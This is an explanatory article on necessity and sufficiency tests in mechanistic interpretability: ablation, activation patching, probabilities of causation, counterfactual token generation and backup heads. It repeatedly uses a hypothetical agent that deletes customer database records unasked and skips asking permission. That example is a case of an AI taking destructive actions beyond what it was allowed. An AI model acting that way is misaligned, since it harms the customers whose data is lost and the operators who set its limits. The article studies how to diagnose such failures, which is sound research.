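# Necessity and sufficiency tests of single-mechanism explanations for harmful AI behavior

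## What is being tested, and the parts of a model involved

Necessity and sufficiency tests are experiments on the inside of an AI model that test the claim that one particular part of the model caused a particular behavior. Such claims tend to come up after something has gone wrong. Suppose a company uses a language model as an agent, which can run commands on a computer and act on the results, and the agent deletes a customer database without being asked. An investigator feeds the same text through the model again, records the numbers it computes, and sees that a pattern researchers associate with urgency was strong just before the deletion. The investigator concludes that this pattern caused the deletion.

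That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The recording shows that the pattern was active, but not whether the model would have behaved differently without it. To find out, researchers have to change the pattern and run the model again. In a necessity test, they remove the suspected part and check whether the harmful behavior stops. In a sufficiency test, they switch the part on where the harmful behavior is absent and check whether the behavior appears. The suspected part is called the *mechanism*, and the claim that it alone accounts for the behavior is a *single-mechanism explanation*. The tests come from mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to explain what models do from their internal computations.

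### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current chatbots and agents run on the transformer, a kind of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers (a vector) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. After the last layer, it produces a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

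A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes at a given layer and token. They vary with the input text, whereas the model's weights are fixed after training. Most necessity and sufficiency tests alter the activations without changing the weights.

Each token has a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes it as a channel through which the model's components exchange information. At any point the stream is, to a good approximation, the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Experimenters can therefore subtract one contribution, leave the others in place, and let the later layers compute from the altered vector.

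Two kinds of component do the adding. *Attention heads* carry information from one token to another. If a contract names a supplier on its first page, an attention head can carry that name to a later sentence where the model uses it. The other kind, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately. It contains many *neurons*, each of which computes a single number.

Early interpretability researchers looked for causes in individual neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognizable thing, such as the color blue. Many others respond strongly to several things with no evident connection, so an investigator learns little from a high value on one of them. One proposed reason is that models have to store more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons that also serve other concepts. This is still a hypothesis, but it has led researchers to study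 units other than neurons.

The simplest of these is the *direction*. An activation with several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space that researchers take to stand for a concept or a disposition. The further an activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. One common way to find a direction is to average the activations over texts that show honesty, for example, average them again over texts that show dishonesty, and take the difference between the two averages.

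With that recipe, researchers must already know which concept they are looking for. They can avoid this requirement by using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second neural network that learns a large dictionary of directions from the first network's activations. It rewrites each activation as the sum of a few dictionary entries, called *features*, plus an error for whatever they fail to reproduce. People or other language models then look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label such as "urgency", which is a guess about what the feature responds to. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that sparse autoencoders do not yield a unique decomposition of a model's activity, so a second autoencoder may divide the same activations differently.

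Finally, a *circuit* is a set of parts together with the connections between them. The best-known example lets a model continue a repeated phrase. If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text and "Harry" appears again, one attention head has already marked the earlier "Potter" as coming after "Harry". A second head, working at the new "Harry", uses this mark to find "Potter" and makes it a likely next token. The second head cannot do this without the first, so it is only part of the mechanism for repetition.

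### Active is not the same as used

Suppose the investigator in the deleted-database example goes through a hundred of the agent's transcripts and finds that the urgency feature was strong in most of those where the agent deleted something and weak in most of the others. This correlation fits the explanation that the feature drives the deletions, but it fits equally well if something else causes both and neither affects the other. For example, the transcripts with deletions may be the ones where the user mentioned a deadline. The deadline could activate the urgency feature and, through a quite different part of the model, lead the agent to skip the step where it would ask for permission.

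An intervention can separate the two explanations, but more transcripts of the same kind would not. The investigator keeps the prompt unchanged, including the deadline, and holds the feature at zero while the model runs. Deletions should become rarer if the first explanation is right and continue as before if the second is right, though they may also continue because another part of the model takes over the feature's role. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about refusal, when a model declines a request. Activations at some layer may predict refusal very well because an earlier concept affects both.

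A model can compute something and then not use it. A transformer constantly adds to its residual stream, and some of what it adds is left over from earlier processing. Researchers often read the stream with a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to recognize a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations. A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed features that a truth probe relied on but that the model's output was less sensitive to. This mainly disrupted the probe's readings and seldom changed the model's answers.

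Activations can also affect a model's output even when a probe can read little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects, in which a probe could recover little about the count from some activations, yet swapping those activations changed the answer. An investigator who only reads the internals can therefore pick a part that doesn't cause the behavior and miss one that does.

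A successful intervention shows that changing a part changes the behavior. It does not show what the part computes, as Hu and colleagues stress, or whether changing other parts would have had the same effect. In the refusal example, Joshi and colleagues would let a researcher conclude that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism or that the result holds for new kinds of prompt. They also distinguish the average effect of an intervention over many prompts from its effect on a single occasion. The investigator in the database case wants to know whether the agent would have left the database alone that day if the feature had been off. This is harder to answer, partly because the agent might have left it alone anyway.

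### Why behavior has to be a rate

A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt. The model supplies probabilities for the next token, and the software makes a weighted random draw from them. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks something other than the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the outputs of commercial models can vary even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most likely token. Small differences in how the hardware rounds and groups its calculations can change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely.

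The variation is larger for agents. Websites respond slowly or not at all, tools return errors, and each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the same coding agents repeatedly on the same tasks. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these differences grew into different ways of solving the problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a single run as one draw from the possible runs.

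A statement like "the agent deletes the database" is shorthand for a rate. If the agent does it in one run out of five, and an investigator removes the urgency feature and sees no deletion in five runs, that is weak evidence that the removal worked, because an unaltered agent would also produce five clean runs about a third of the time. Twenty clean runs would be much better evidence, since an unaltered agent would produce them only about once in ninety attempts. Rare harms are harder to test. If the agent deletes the database once in a thousand runs, an unaltered agent would produce a thousand clean runs more than a third of the time.

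In a necessity test, "the harm disappears" means its rate falls by more than chance would explain. In a sufficiency test, "the harm appears" means its rate rises above the unaltered model's rate on the same prompts.

### The appeal of a single cause

After a failure, people want a single-mechanism explanation because it suggests a fix, such as subtracting the direction or setting an alarm on the feature. The company can also report it to customers or a regulator in a sentence or two.

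Investigators of industrial and transport accidents are familiar with the wish to find a single cause, and they distrust it. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, calls it "root cause seduction", a phrase that slides hosted by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF credit to John Carroll. On this view, believing in one root cause gives people an illusion of control. They fix the symptom but not the process that produced it, and the same accident happens again.

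The MIT slides examine the 2006 crash of Comair Flight 5191 at Lexington, Kentucky. The crew took off from the wrong runway, which was too short for their aircraft, but other factors also contributed. Construction had changed the taxi route, and the crew's airport chart did not show the new one. The airport had faxed the airline a notice about local conditions, but the airline did not include it in the flight papers. A single controller, short of sleep, was doing two jobs in the tower and cleared the aircraft for takeoff while it stood at the wrong runway.

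The psychologist James Reason found this pattern across a group of major accidents, in which several chains of causes came together, each necessary and none sufficient alone. Without the crew's mistake there is no crash, so the mistake passes a necessity test. The missing notice and the tired controller might pass as well. An investigator who tested only the crew's mistake would be right that it was necessary, but would explain the crash poorly.

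Experiments have to settle, case by case, whether a harmful behavior in a language model resembles the Lexington crash. Some behaviors may depend on one narrow part of the model, but there are reasons not to assume this. Barez and colleagues note that many model behaviors draw on information spread over many components and on redundant pathways. Hu and colleagues draw a warning from neuroscience. Researchers who had found single brain cells that respond to faces first proposed such cells as the answer to how the brain represents objects, and later work turned to patterns across many cells. Hu and colleagues think interpretability research has followed a similar path and tends to assume that a behavior is organized at whatever level the method happened to return a result. The investigator of the database deletion searched a dictionary of features for one that was strong beforehand, so the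 search could hardly have returned anything except a feature, whatever the real cause was.

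## What necessary and sufficient mean for a model's behavior

In logic, a condition is necessary if the outcome never happens without it, and sufficient if the outcome always happens with it. Hardly any part of a language model meets either standard, because the same prompt can lead to harmful behavior on one run and not on the next. Researchers therefore need definitions of necessity and sufficiency that allow for degrees. Medicine and law need them too, because many people who breathe in a toxic dust stay healthy, while others fall ill without any exposure.

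The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined three such quantities in 1999, and *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) works out how precisely data can determine them. The definitions apply to a possible cause X and an outcome Y, each either present or absent. Here X means the mechanism is intact, and Y means the agent does the harm. Y₁ is the outcome of a run with the mechanism intact, and Y₀ is the outcome of the same run with it removed. Each outcome equals 1 if the agent does the harm and 0 if it does not.

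- The *probability of necessity* (PN) concerns runs where the mechanism was intact and the harm happened. It is the probability that the harm would not have happened without the mechanism: P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y₁ = 1).
- The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) concerns runs where the mechanism was absent and no harm happened. It is the probability that the harm would have happened with the mechanism in place: P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y₀ = 0).
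- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS) concerns all runs. It is the probability that a run would end in harm with the mechanism and not without it: P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0).

Each definition compares the outcome of a run with the mechanism to the outcome of the same run without it, and only one of these outcomes happens. Researchers therefore can't count the runs that meet either definition, but they can use the rates of harm with and without the mechanism to set limits on the number.

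### An agent that deletes records

Suppose an agent that tidies a customer database sometimes deletes records it should keep. A researcher runs it 100 times on a set of prompts and sees 30 deletions. The researcher then removes a suspected mechanism, runs the agent 100 times on the same prompts, and sees 3 deletions. Because the researcher decided which runs had the mechanism, the two groups of runs do not differ in any other systematic way. Tian and Pearl call this condition exogeneity.

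If we fix a run's randomness, such as the random draws that pick its tokens, then whether it deletes records depends only on whether the mechanism is present. There are four kinds of run: those that delete records in both cases, only with the mechanism, only without it, or in neither case. The researcher's results don't fully determine how many runs are of each kind. Of the 3 runs that delete without the mechanism, anywhere from none to all could be runs that would also have deleted with it.

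| Kind of run | Count at one extreme | Count at the other |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes only with the mechanism | 27 | 30 |
| Deletes either way | 3 | 0 |
| Deletes only without the mechanism | 0 | 3 |
| Never deletes | 70 | 67 |

Both columns have 30 deletions with the mechanism and 3 without it. PNS is the share of runs in the first row, so it lies between 0.27 and 0.30. Of the 30 runs that delete with the mechanism intact, between 27 and 30 would not have deleted without it, so PN lies between 0.90 and 1. Of the 97 runs that do not delete when the mechanism is gone, between 27 and 30 would have deleted with it, so PS lies between about 0.28 and 0.31.

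If the rate of harm is p with the mechanism and a lower rate q without it, PNS lies between p − q and the smaller of p and 1 − q. Dividing both bounds by p gives the bounds for PN, and dividing them by 1 − q gives those for PS. Tian and Pearl proved that these bounds are sharp, so narrowing them requires information beyond the two rates.

Further assumptions can narrow the bounds on PN. If the mechanism never prevents a deletion, the third row of the table is empty and the first column is the right one, so PN is exactly 0.90. This assumption, called monotonicity, does not always hold, because an agent in a hurry might skip the cleanup step in which it would otherwise have deleted the records. Knowing some of the causal relationships can also tighten the bounds, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains.

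The mechanism in this example is nearly necessary but only weakly sufficient. There is no contradiction, because PN and PS describe different runs. Almost every run that went wrong needed the mechanism. But most of the runs that went well without it would also have gone well with it, because something else that a deletion requires was missing. Perhaps the agent deletes records only if it has opened the live database instead of a test copy, and it does that in about three runs out of ten. For the company, removing the mechanism would prevent about nine deletions in ten, while an alarm that went off whenever the mechanism was present would be false seven times in ten. (PS here concerns putting the mechanism back on the same prompts. Switching it on in new situations is a different test, which a later section takes up.)

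These calculations treat the two rates as exact, but 100 runs give only rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 40% for the first rate and about 1% to 8% for the second. The lower limit for PN, calculated as 0.90 from the counts, could therefore be anywhere from about 0.68 to 0.97. With 1,000 runs in each group and the same rates, that range would narrow to about 0.86 to 0.93. Even if more runs confirmed a lower limit of 0.90, PN could still be anywhere between 0.90 and 1, because nobody can observe both outcomes of one run.

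In *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) give a method for choosing how many samples are needed to estimate such limits within a chosen margin of error. The lower limit for PNS is the larger of zero and p − q. They warn that the standard bootstrap (estimating error by resampling one's own data) gives wrong intervals when p − q is close to zero, which happens when removing the mechanism hardly changes the rate.

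### Causes that combine

Many harms have more than one cause, and the result of a test then depends on how the causes combine. Suppose an agent has two mechanisms, A and B, and either one alone makes it delete records. If both are active, removing just one doesn't stop the deletions, because the other still produces them. Testing them one at a time will therefore show that neither is necessary, although removing both stops the deletions. Each is still sufficient, because switching on either one when both are off produces a deletion. Researchers have found backup mechanisms of this kind in real models.

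If the agent instead deletes records only when A and B are both active, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. Removing either one stops the deletions, but switching on A has no effect unless B is already active.

The probabilities also depend on the prompts. In the first arrangement (A or B), suppose that A is always active and B is active in 90% of runs. Removing A lowers the deletion rate from 100% to 90%, so PN is 0.10. If the same model is tested on prompts where B is active in only 10% of runs, removing A lowers the rate to 10% and PN is 0.90. In the second arrangement (A and B), if B is active in 30% of runs, PN for A is 1 and PS is 0.30. The record-deletion example looks much like this second arrangement, plus some other route that accounts for the three remaining deletions.

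The philosopher J. L. Mackie considered a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not enough by itself, because there also had to be flammable material nearby. It was not necessary either, because the house could have burned down in other ways. But it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough. Mackie called this an INUS condition, which *INUS Analysis of Causation* (2004), a university handout, defines as an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. If the agent deletes records when A and B are both active, or when a third mechanism, C, is active, then A is an INUS condition. A can fail both tests, because removing it while C is active does not stop the deletions, and activating it alone does not cause them.

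Mackie thought that by the cause of a single event we ordinarily mean something "necessary in the circumstances", without which the event would not have occurred. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* lists overdetermination, where two causes are present and each would have been enough, among the problems with this account. Courts have faced this problem in cases where two fires merge and destroy a house. Each person who lit one of the fires can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway.

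The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), which gives a more sensible answer. Under this test, something contributed to an outcome if it belonged to a set of conditions that were actually present and together sufficient, and that set would not have been sufficient without it. Each of the two fires passes. So does A when A and B are both active and either would be enough, because the set of conditions that excludes B is sufficient with A but not without it. An investigator can check this by removing B first, confirming that the deletions continue, and then removing A as well to see whether they stop.

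### The rate of harm and one past harm

The experiment directly supports the general claim that removing the mechanism lowers the deletion rate from 30% to 3%. After an incident, however, the claim at issue is usually about a single run. Tian and Pearl make a similar distinction, applying necessity to a specific event and sufficiency to the general tendency of one kind of event to produce another.

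The two claims can differ widely, as their invented lawsuit over a drug illustrates. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who receive the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who do not. On these figures alone, the drug seems to account for about an eighth of the deaths among patients who took it. But there are also records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Half of them took it, and 2 in 1,000 users died, compared with 28 in 1,000 nonusers. Because nonusers are half the population, their deaths come to 14 per 1,000 of the whole population, which is the same as the death rate expected from the trial if nobody takes the drug. Every user who died would therefore have survived without it, so PN is 1.

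Tian and Pearl chose their numbers to illustrate this difficulty, but an investigator of an AI incident can face it too. If the mechanism becomes active by itself only in unusual conversations, the rate on ordinary test prompts may be a poor guide to the conversation that went wrong. Even if the test prompts closely resemble that conversation, a PN of at least 0.90 is an average over all the deletions in the test, and the deletion under investigation may be an exception.

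To get closer to the single run, researchers can repeat it with the same luck. The standard tool is the Gumbel-max trick, which Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, used to examine what would have happened to individual patients under a different treatment policy. Applied to a language model, it changes how the software draws each token. The software takes the logarithm of every token's probability, adds a separate random number to each (drawn from a skewed distribution called the Gumbel distribution), and picks the token with the largest sum:

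next token = the t with the largest value of log pₜ + uₜ

This method picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. All the randomness is in the numbers uₜ, so a researcher can record them, remove the mechanism, and rerun the model with the same numbers, changing only the probabilities pₜ.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, edited a model's text and regenerated the rest with the same random numbers. They stored the state of the random number generator at every token, because reusing only the seed in a rerun that starts partway through the text would match the random numbers to the wrong tokens. In one test, a model wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, and they changed the name to Maeve and regenerated everything after the first sentence. With fresh random numbers, the story diverged from the original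 after a few words. With the original random numbers, it followed the original for a while before diverging, and a sad ending became a happy one. Other trivial edits, such as renaming the ship, also changed the story.

If an edit unrelated to the harm can change what the model writes, one rerun in which the model deletes nothing does not show that the edited mechanism had any special connection with deleting. Someone investigating an incident has to compare that rerun with reruns after irrelevant edits of a similar size.

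Usually nobody has recorded the random numbers used to generate a text. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, showed how to draw numbers that could have produced an existing text and reuse them with an altered model. In one case, they edited GPT-2 XL, an older language model, to try to make it place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the museum in Paris and regenerated them with the edited one. About 55% now placed it in Rome, and the rest still placed it in Paris. Someone who knew only that the edit works on average could not have predicted which sentences it would change.

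### Why two noise models can disagree

The Gumbel-max trick is one way to turn probabilities into tokens. Another common method divides a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks a random point on the line. The order of the segments is arbitrary and doesn't affect how often each token comes up, but it does affect which token the same point would have landed on if the probabilities had been different.

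Oberst and Sontag give an example in which an intervention changes the probabilities of four outcomes from 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Each outcome occupies a segment of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, and a random point on the line selects the outcome. If the second outcome occurred, the intervention with the same random point would have produced the third outcome if the segments are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4, but the fourth if they are ordered 1, 2, 4, 3. No experiment can determine which order is right, because both give the same probabilities before and after the intervention.

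In the worst case, the rates don't determine at all whether a particular run would have turned out differently without the mechanism. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) constructs two noise models that match the same rates, but the outcome would certainly have changed under one and certainly have stayed the same under the other. If 30 of 100 runs end in a deletion both before and after the mechanism is removed, the removal may have made no difference to any run, or it may have prevented all 30 original deletions and caused 30 new ones.

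Supporters of the Gumbel-max trick defend it because it satisfies counterfactual stability, which allows an intervention to change one outcome to another only if it raised the new outcome's probability relative to the original's. In Oberst and Sontag's example, this rules out a switch from the second outcome to the third, because the third's probability fell while the second's stayed the same. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) defines the property for replacing one model with another, which is similar to removing a mechanism. With only two possible outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, so PN would be exactly 0.90 if a deletion depended on a single token choice between deleting and not deleting. But an agent's run can contain thousands of choices, and the property holds for each choice separately, not for the run as a whole. Chatzi and colleagues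 add that other noise models have the same property, and that common settings that exclude unlikely tokens can break it.

Beckers rejects holding the noise fixed as a general way to work out what would have happened, arguing that a language model's draws are meant to be truly random, so there is no hidden noise to hold fixed. To find out what the model might have done with a different prompt, one runs it on that prompt. Holding the noise fixed favors results close to the original, which is useful for some purposes but makes it harder to explain why something happened. Beckers deals only with changes to the prompt and leaves changes inside the model for later work. If the argument also applies to those changes, the agent in the example would have had a 3% probability of deleting the records without the mechanism, and PN would be 0.97.

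That answer is reasonable and lies within the bounds of 0.90 and 1, as does the 0.90 that monotonicity gives. The choice of noise model matters little when the bounds are this narrow, but when they are wide, an investigator who reports that a harm "would not have happened" has to say which noise model the claim relies on. For agents, records of the token draws also omit slow websites, failed tools and anything else outside the model.

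### What patching shows

Many claims about mechanisms rest on *patching*, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, the researcher might copy an activation from a run where the model refused a request into a run where it complied. If the model now refuses, the researcher has found what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle, a part that shifts the output on average over the tested prompts when it is changed. In their view, calling it *the* mechanism for refusal adds two claims. The first is that the part is necessary, meaning that for a given prompt the output would have been different without it. The second is that it is unique, meaning that no other part would have served as well. Other pathways may be equally sufficient, and to rule them out a researcher has to specify the alternatives under consideration and test them.

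They also compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports, though that share depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes".

Joshi and colleagues are right about uniqueness but stricter than they need to be about necessity. They hold that necessity is a claim about a specific input and that experiments on average effects cannot establish it. But the record-deletion experiment put PN between 0.90 and 1, apart from sampling error, without any assumption about noise. That is strong evidence of necessity across the tested runs, though it does not establish necessity in any single run. At temperature zero, a researcher can test a single run directly by removing the part and rerunning the prompt, as long as rounding differences do not interfere. Patching alone provides neither kind of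 evidence. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions, by disrupting the part in a run that shows the behavior and inserting it in a run that does not.

Some studies use the terms necessity and sufficiency without testing for either. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) to choose which attention heads to alter to make a language model less toxic. They could not observe both outcomes for the same text, so they estimated a lower bound on PNS from recorded activations. For each head, they fitted a linear model that predicts whether a text is toxic from the head's output and an estimate of the topic, style and other context that affects many heads at once. They then ranked the heads by score and steered the highest-scoring ones away from toxicity.

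Wang and colleagues' method reduced toxicity by up to 5.34% more than the methods they compared it with, and it selected heads seven times faster. These results show that the selected heads are useful for steering the model. But the score comes from correlations adjusted for context, so it is only as reliable as that adjustment. Wang and colleagues do not claim full causal identification, and they offer tests that mask the heads as supporting evidence. A high score is therefore weaker evidence than the PNS of 0.27 to 0.30 in the record-deletion example, where the researcher actually removed the mechanism.

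### Four patterns of results

The two tests can produce four combinations of results. The table shows what each combination would support under ideal conditions, where the interventions change only the mechanism, the mechanism's activations stay within the range the model normally produces, and the tests include enough runs on prompts like the ones of interest.

| When the mechanism is removed | When it is switched on where the harm is absent | What the results support |
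|---|---|---|
| The harm stops | The harm appears | The mechanism controls the harm on these prompts, and no other route takes over when it is gone. It may not be unique, since a part earlier or later in the same chain can give the same results. |
| The harm stops | No harm appears | The mechanism is needed but works only together with something else, as A does when the agent needs both A and B. |
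| The harm continues | The harm appears | The mechanism is one of several routes to the harm, or a handle that can produce it although the model was not using it in the original runs. |
| The harm continues | No harm appears | There is no sign that the mechanism causes the harm by itself. It could still be an INUS condition whose partner was missing in one test and for which another route substituted in the other. Only tests on combinations of mechanisms can rule this out. |

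## Removing a mechanism, and why the behavior may survive

To run a necessity test, researchers remove a mechanism from a working model by replacing its output with another value, an operation called *ablation*. They have to choose some value, even if it is zero, because later layers read the residual stream whatever it contains. Different ablation methods can lead to different conclusions about the same mechanism. Even when the removal works, the behavior may continue because other parts of the model compensate.

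### Ways to remove a mechanism

Suppose one neuron in the database agent takes the value 8 when the user's prompt mentions a deadline and 4 when the same prompt leaves the deadline out. An investigator suspects that this neuron makes the agent delete records under time pressure.

*Zero ablation* sets the neuron to 0, so that it adds nothing to the residual stream. This may remove more than the investigator wants. The neuron's value is at least 4 on both prompts, and later layers may rely on that constant amount for purposes unrelated to deadlines.

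*Mean ablation* sets the neuron to its average over a reference set of prompts, which is 6 if half of them mention a deadline. This keeps the neuron's average activation but removes its variation between prompts. The result therefore shows whether the model uses the neuron to tell these prompts apart.

*Resample ablation* replaces the neuron's value with its value on another prompt chosen at random, which here would be 8 or 4. Unlike an average, the replacement is always a value the neuron actually takes. The test shows whether the model's behavior depends on which prompt the neuron's value came from. A single random draw reveals little, so researchers average the results over many draws.

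When the mechanism is a direction, the usual method is to *project it out*. If r is a vector of length 1, the product x · r measures how far an activation x lies along r. The researcher subtracts that much of r:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

Projecting the direction r = (1, 0) out of the activation x = (3, 4) gives (0, 4). This sets the component along r to zero and leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged. (Some researchers add back the average component along r, which is the equivalent of mean ablation.) Removing the component tests whether the model depends on what r carries at that point in its computation. Later layers can write along r again, so researchers often repeat the projection at every layer.

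For a sparse autoencoder feature, the researcher *clamps* the feature to a chosen value c. If the feature's current value is f and its dictionary direction is d, then

x′ = x + (c − f) d

Setting c to 0 removes the feature and leaves the other features and the autoencoder's error in place. Because dictionary directions overlap, other features may still contribute along d, so this differs from projecting out d. The test shows whether this dictionary entry is necessary, so its result depends on the dictionary and on the label that led the investigator to the entry. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) looked for features that track pain in three language models, and none of the 110 features that passed its filter did so reliably. Of seven features with labels such as "pain and discomfort", only one responded at all, and only in one or two of 15 comparisons. Setting a feature to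 0 when it is already inactive changes nothing, whatever role pain plays in the model.

The remaining method is to *edit the weights*. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the researcher subtracts the part that writes along r:

W′ = W − r rᵀW

After this edit, no layer can write along r on any prompt. The result shows how a permanently altered model would behave, which a developer needs to know before releasing the edit as a fix. The edit is broader than necessary for investigating one incident, because it also affects every earlier token and every unrelated task.

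### The discovery of backups

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small, a language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". A few attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers removed these heads, the model still tended to give the right name because other heads, which they called backup name movers, now contributed more to it.

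In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the model's *logits* for the two names, which are the scores it converts into probabilities. The gap was 2.57 in the intact model, and removing the three main name movers changed it by only 0.28. Someone who ran only that test would conclude that these heads hardly matter.

Also in 2023, McGrath and colleagues removed a layer from Chinchilla 7B, a larger model, and found that other layers compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. McDougall and colleagues then described an attention head in GPT-2 small that works against the model's current prediction. If the model is about to predict "Mary", and "Mary" appeared earlier in the text, this head lowers that word's score. Removing the heads that promote "Mary" leaves the opposing head with less to suppress, so part of the score comes back.

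Rushing and Nanda studied this *self-repair* in 2024 and traced some of it to a rescaling step. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by the stream's size. Removing a large contribution makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions are divided by less and affect the scores more. They traced another part to a small number of neurons in late layers that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

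This history led many researchers to picture a backup head as a dormant spare part that switches on when the main part fails. Gong and colleagues show why such a head would be hard to find. While the name movers are working, removing a perfectly dormant backup has no effect, and neither does removing an irrelevant head, so no measurement of single heads in the intact model is guaranteed to distinguish the two.

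Gong and colleagues remove each head from the intact model and measure the damage, then do the same in a model that has already lost the name movers. They count a head as a backup if removing it does much more damage the second time. Ranking heads by this increase placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they started by removing three other heads that did similar damage, the ranking no longer picked out the backups, so it depended on which heads were missing and not just on how badly the model was disrupted.

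They also removed the name movers while holding the outputs of the top-ranked heads at their values from the intact model. The gap between the two names then fell sharply, which is direct evidence that these heads' response to the removal had sustained the behavior.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead that the parts that seem to step in were active all along. These parts oppose the mechanism in the intact model, and when it weakens they have less to oppose. Removing the mechanism doesn't distinguish this from a backup switching on, because it only compares the model with and without the mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the mechanism by degrees.

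They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single detail, and asked four language models whether each was true. A neuron takes the value a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner. If the experimenter sets the neuron to some value v, the *dose* is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ, where m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

At a dose of +1, the neuron keeps its normal value. At −1, it takes its value from the partner statement. At 0, its value is the midpoint of the two, so it carries no information about which statement the model is reading.

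Researchers describe mean, zero and resample ablation all as removing a neuron, but the three have quite different effects on the deadline neuron. On the prompt with the deadline, m is 6 and Δ is −4. Mean ablation sets the neuron to 6, a dose of 0. Zero ablation gives a dose of −3, far beyond the −1 that corresponds to having no deadline. Resample ablation gives +1 or −1, so about half the time it changes nothing and otherwise it replaces the signal with its opposite.

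The dose also varies between prompts. On another pair, where the neuron takes the values 7.5 and 6.5, mean ablation with the same average of 6 gives a dose of −2. The closer the neuron's values on the two prompts, the larger the dose can become. In the data of Ahmad and colleagues, mean ablation reached a dose of 5.1 in either direction. For one name mover in GPT-2 small, 40% of the sentence pairs received a dose outside the range from −1 to 1, compared with 8% for another.

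Mean ablation can also fail to remove anything. If every prompt in the investigator's reference set mentions a deadline, the neuron's average is 8 and the dose is +1, the same as in the intact model. An investigator can easily make this mistake after an incident, because it is natural to collect prompts that resemble the one that went wrong.

### A straight-line response

In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that contributed heavily to judging a statement. Setting the core to its values from the partner statement reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 52.7% to 56.6%, depending on the model. This method tends to overstate the core's contribution, because a full swap adds support for the wrong answer as well as removing support for the right one.

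They then studied directions in later layers, most of them single neurons, that raise or lower the scores of words connected with truth and falsity. As they changed the core's dose, they measured how much each direction contributed to the correct answer. Within the range from −1 to 1, the contribution E followed a nearly straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. If γ is negative, the direction opposes the core's signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, the direction passes the signal on, and they call it a relay.

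One neuron in the Mistral model has an "own" value of −0.39 and a γ of −0.40. In the intact model, where the dose is +1, it lowers the score gap in favor of the correct answer by about 0.79. With the core neutral it lowers the gap by 0.39, and with the core fully swapped it has almost no effect. A researcher who neutralized the core would see this neuron's contribution rise by 0.40 and might report that a backup had compensated, although the neuron was still lowering the gap, only by less.

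Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the other 13 had slopes indistinguishable from zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model.

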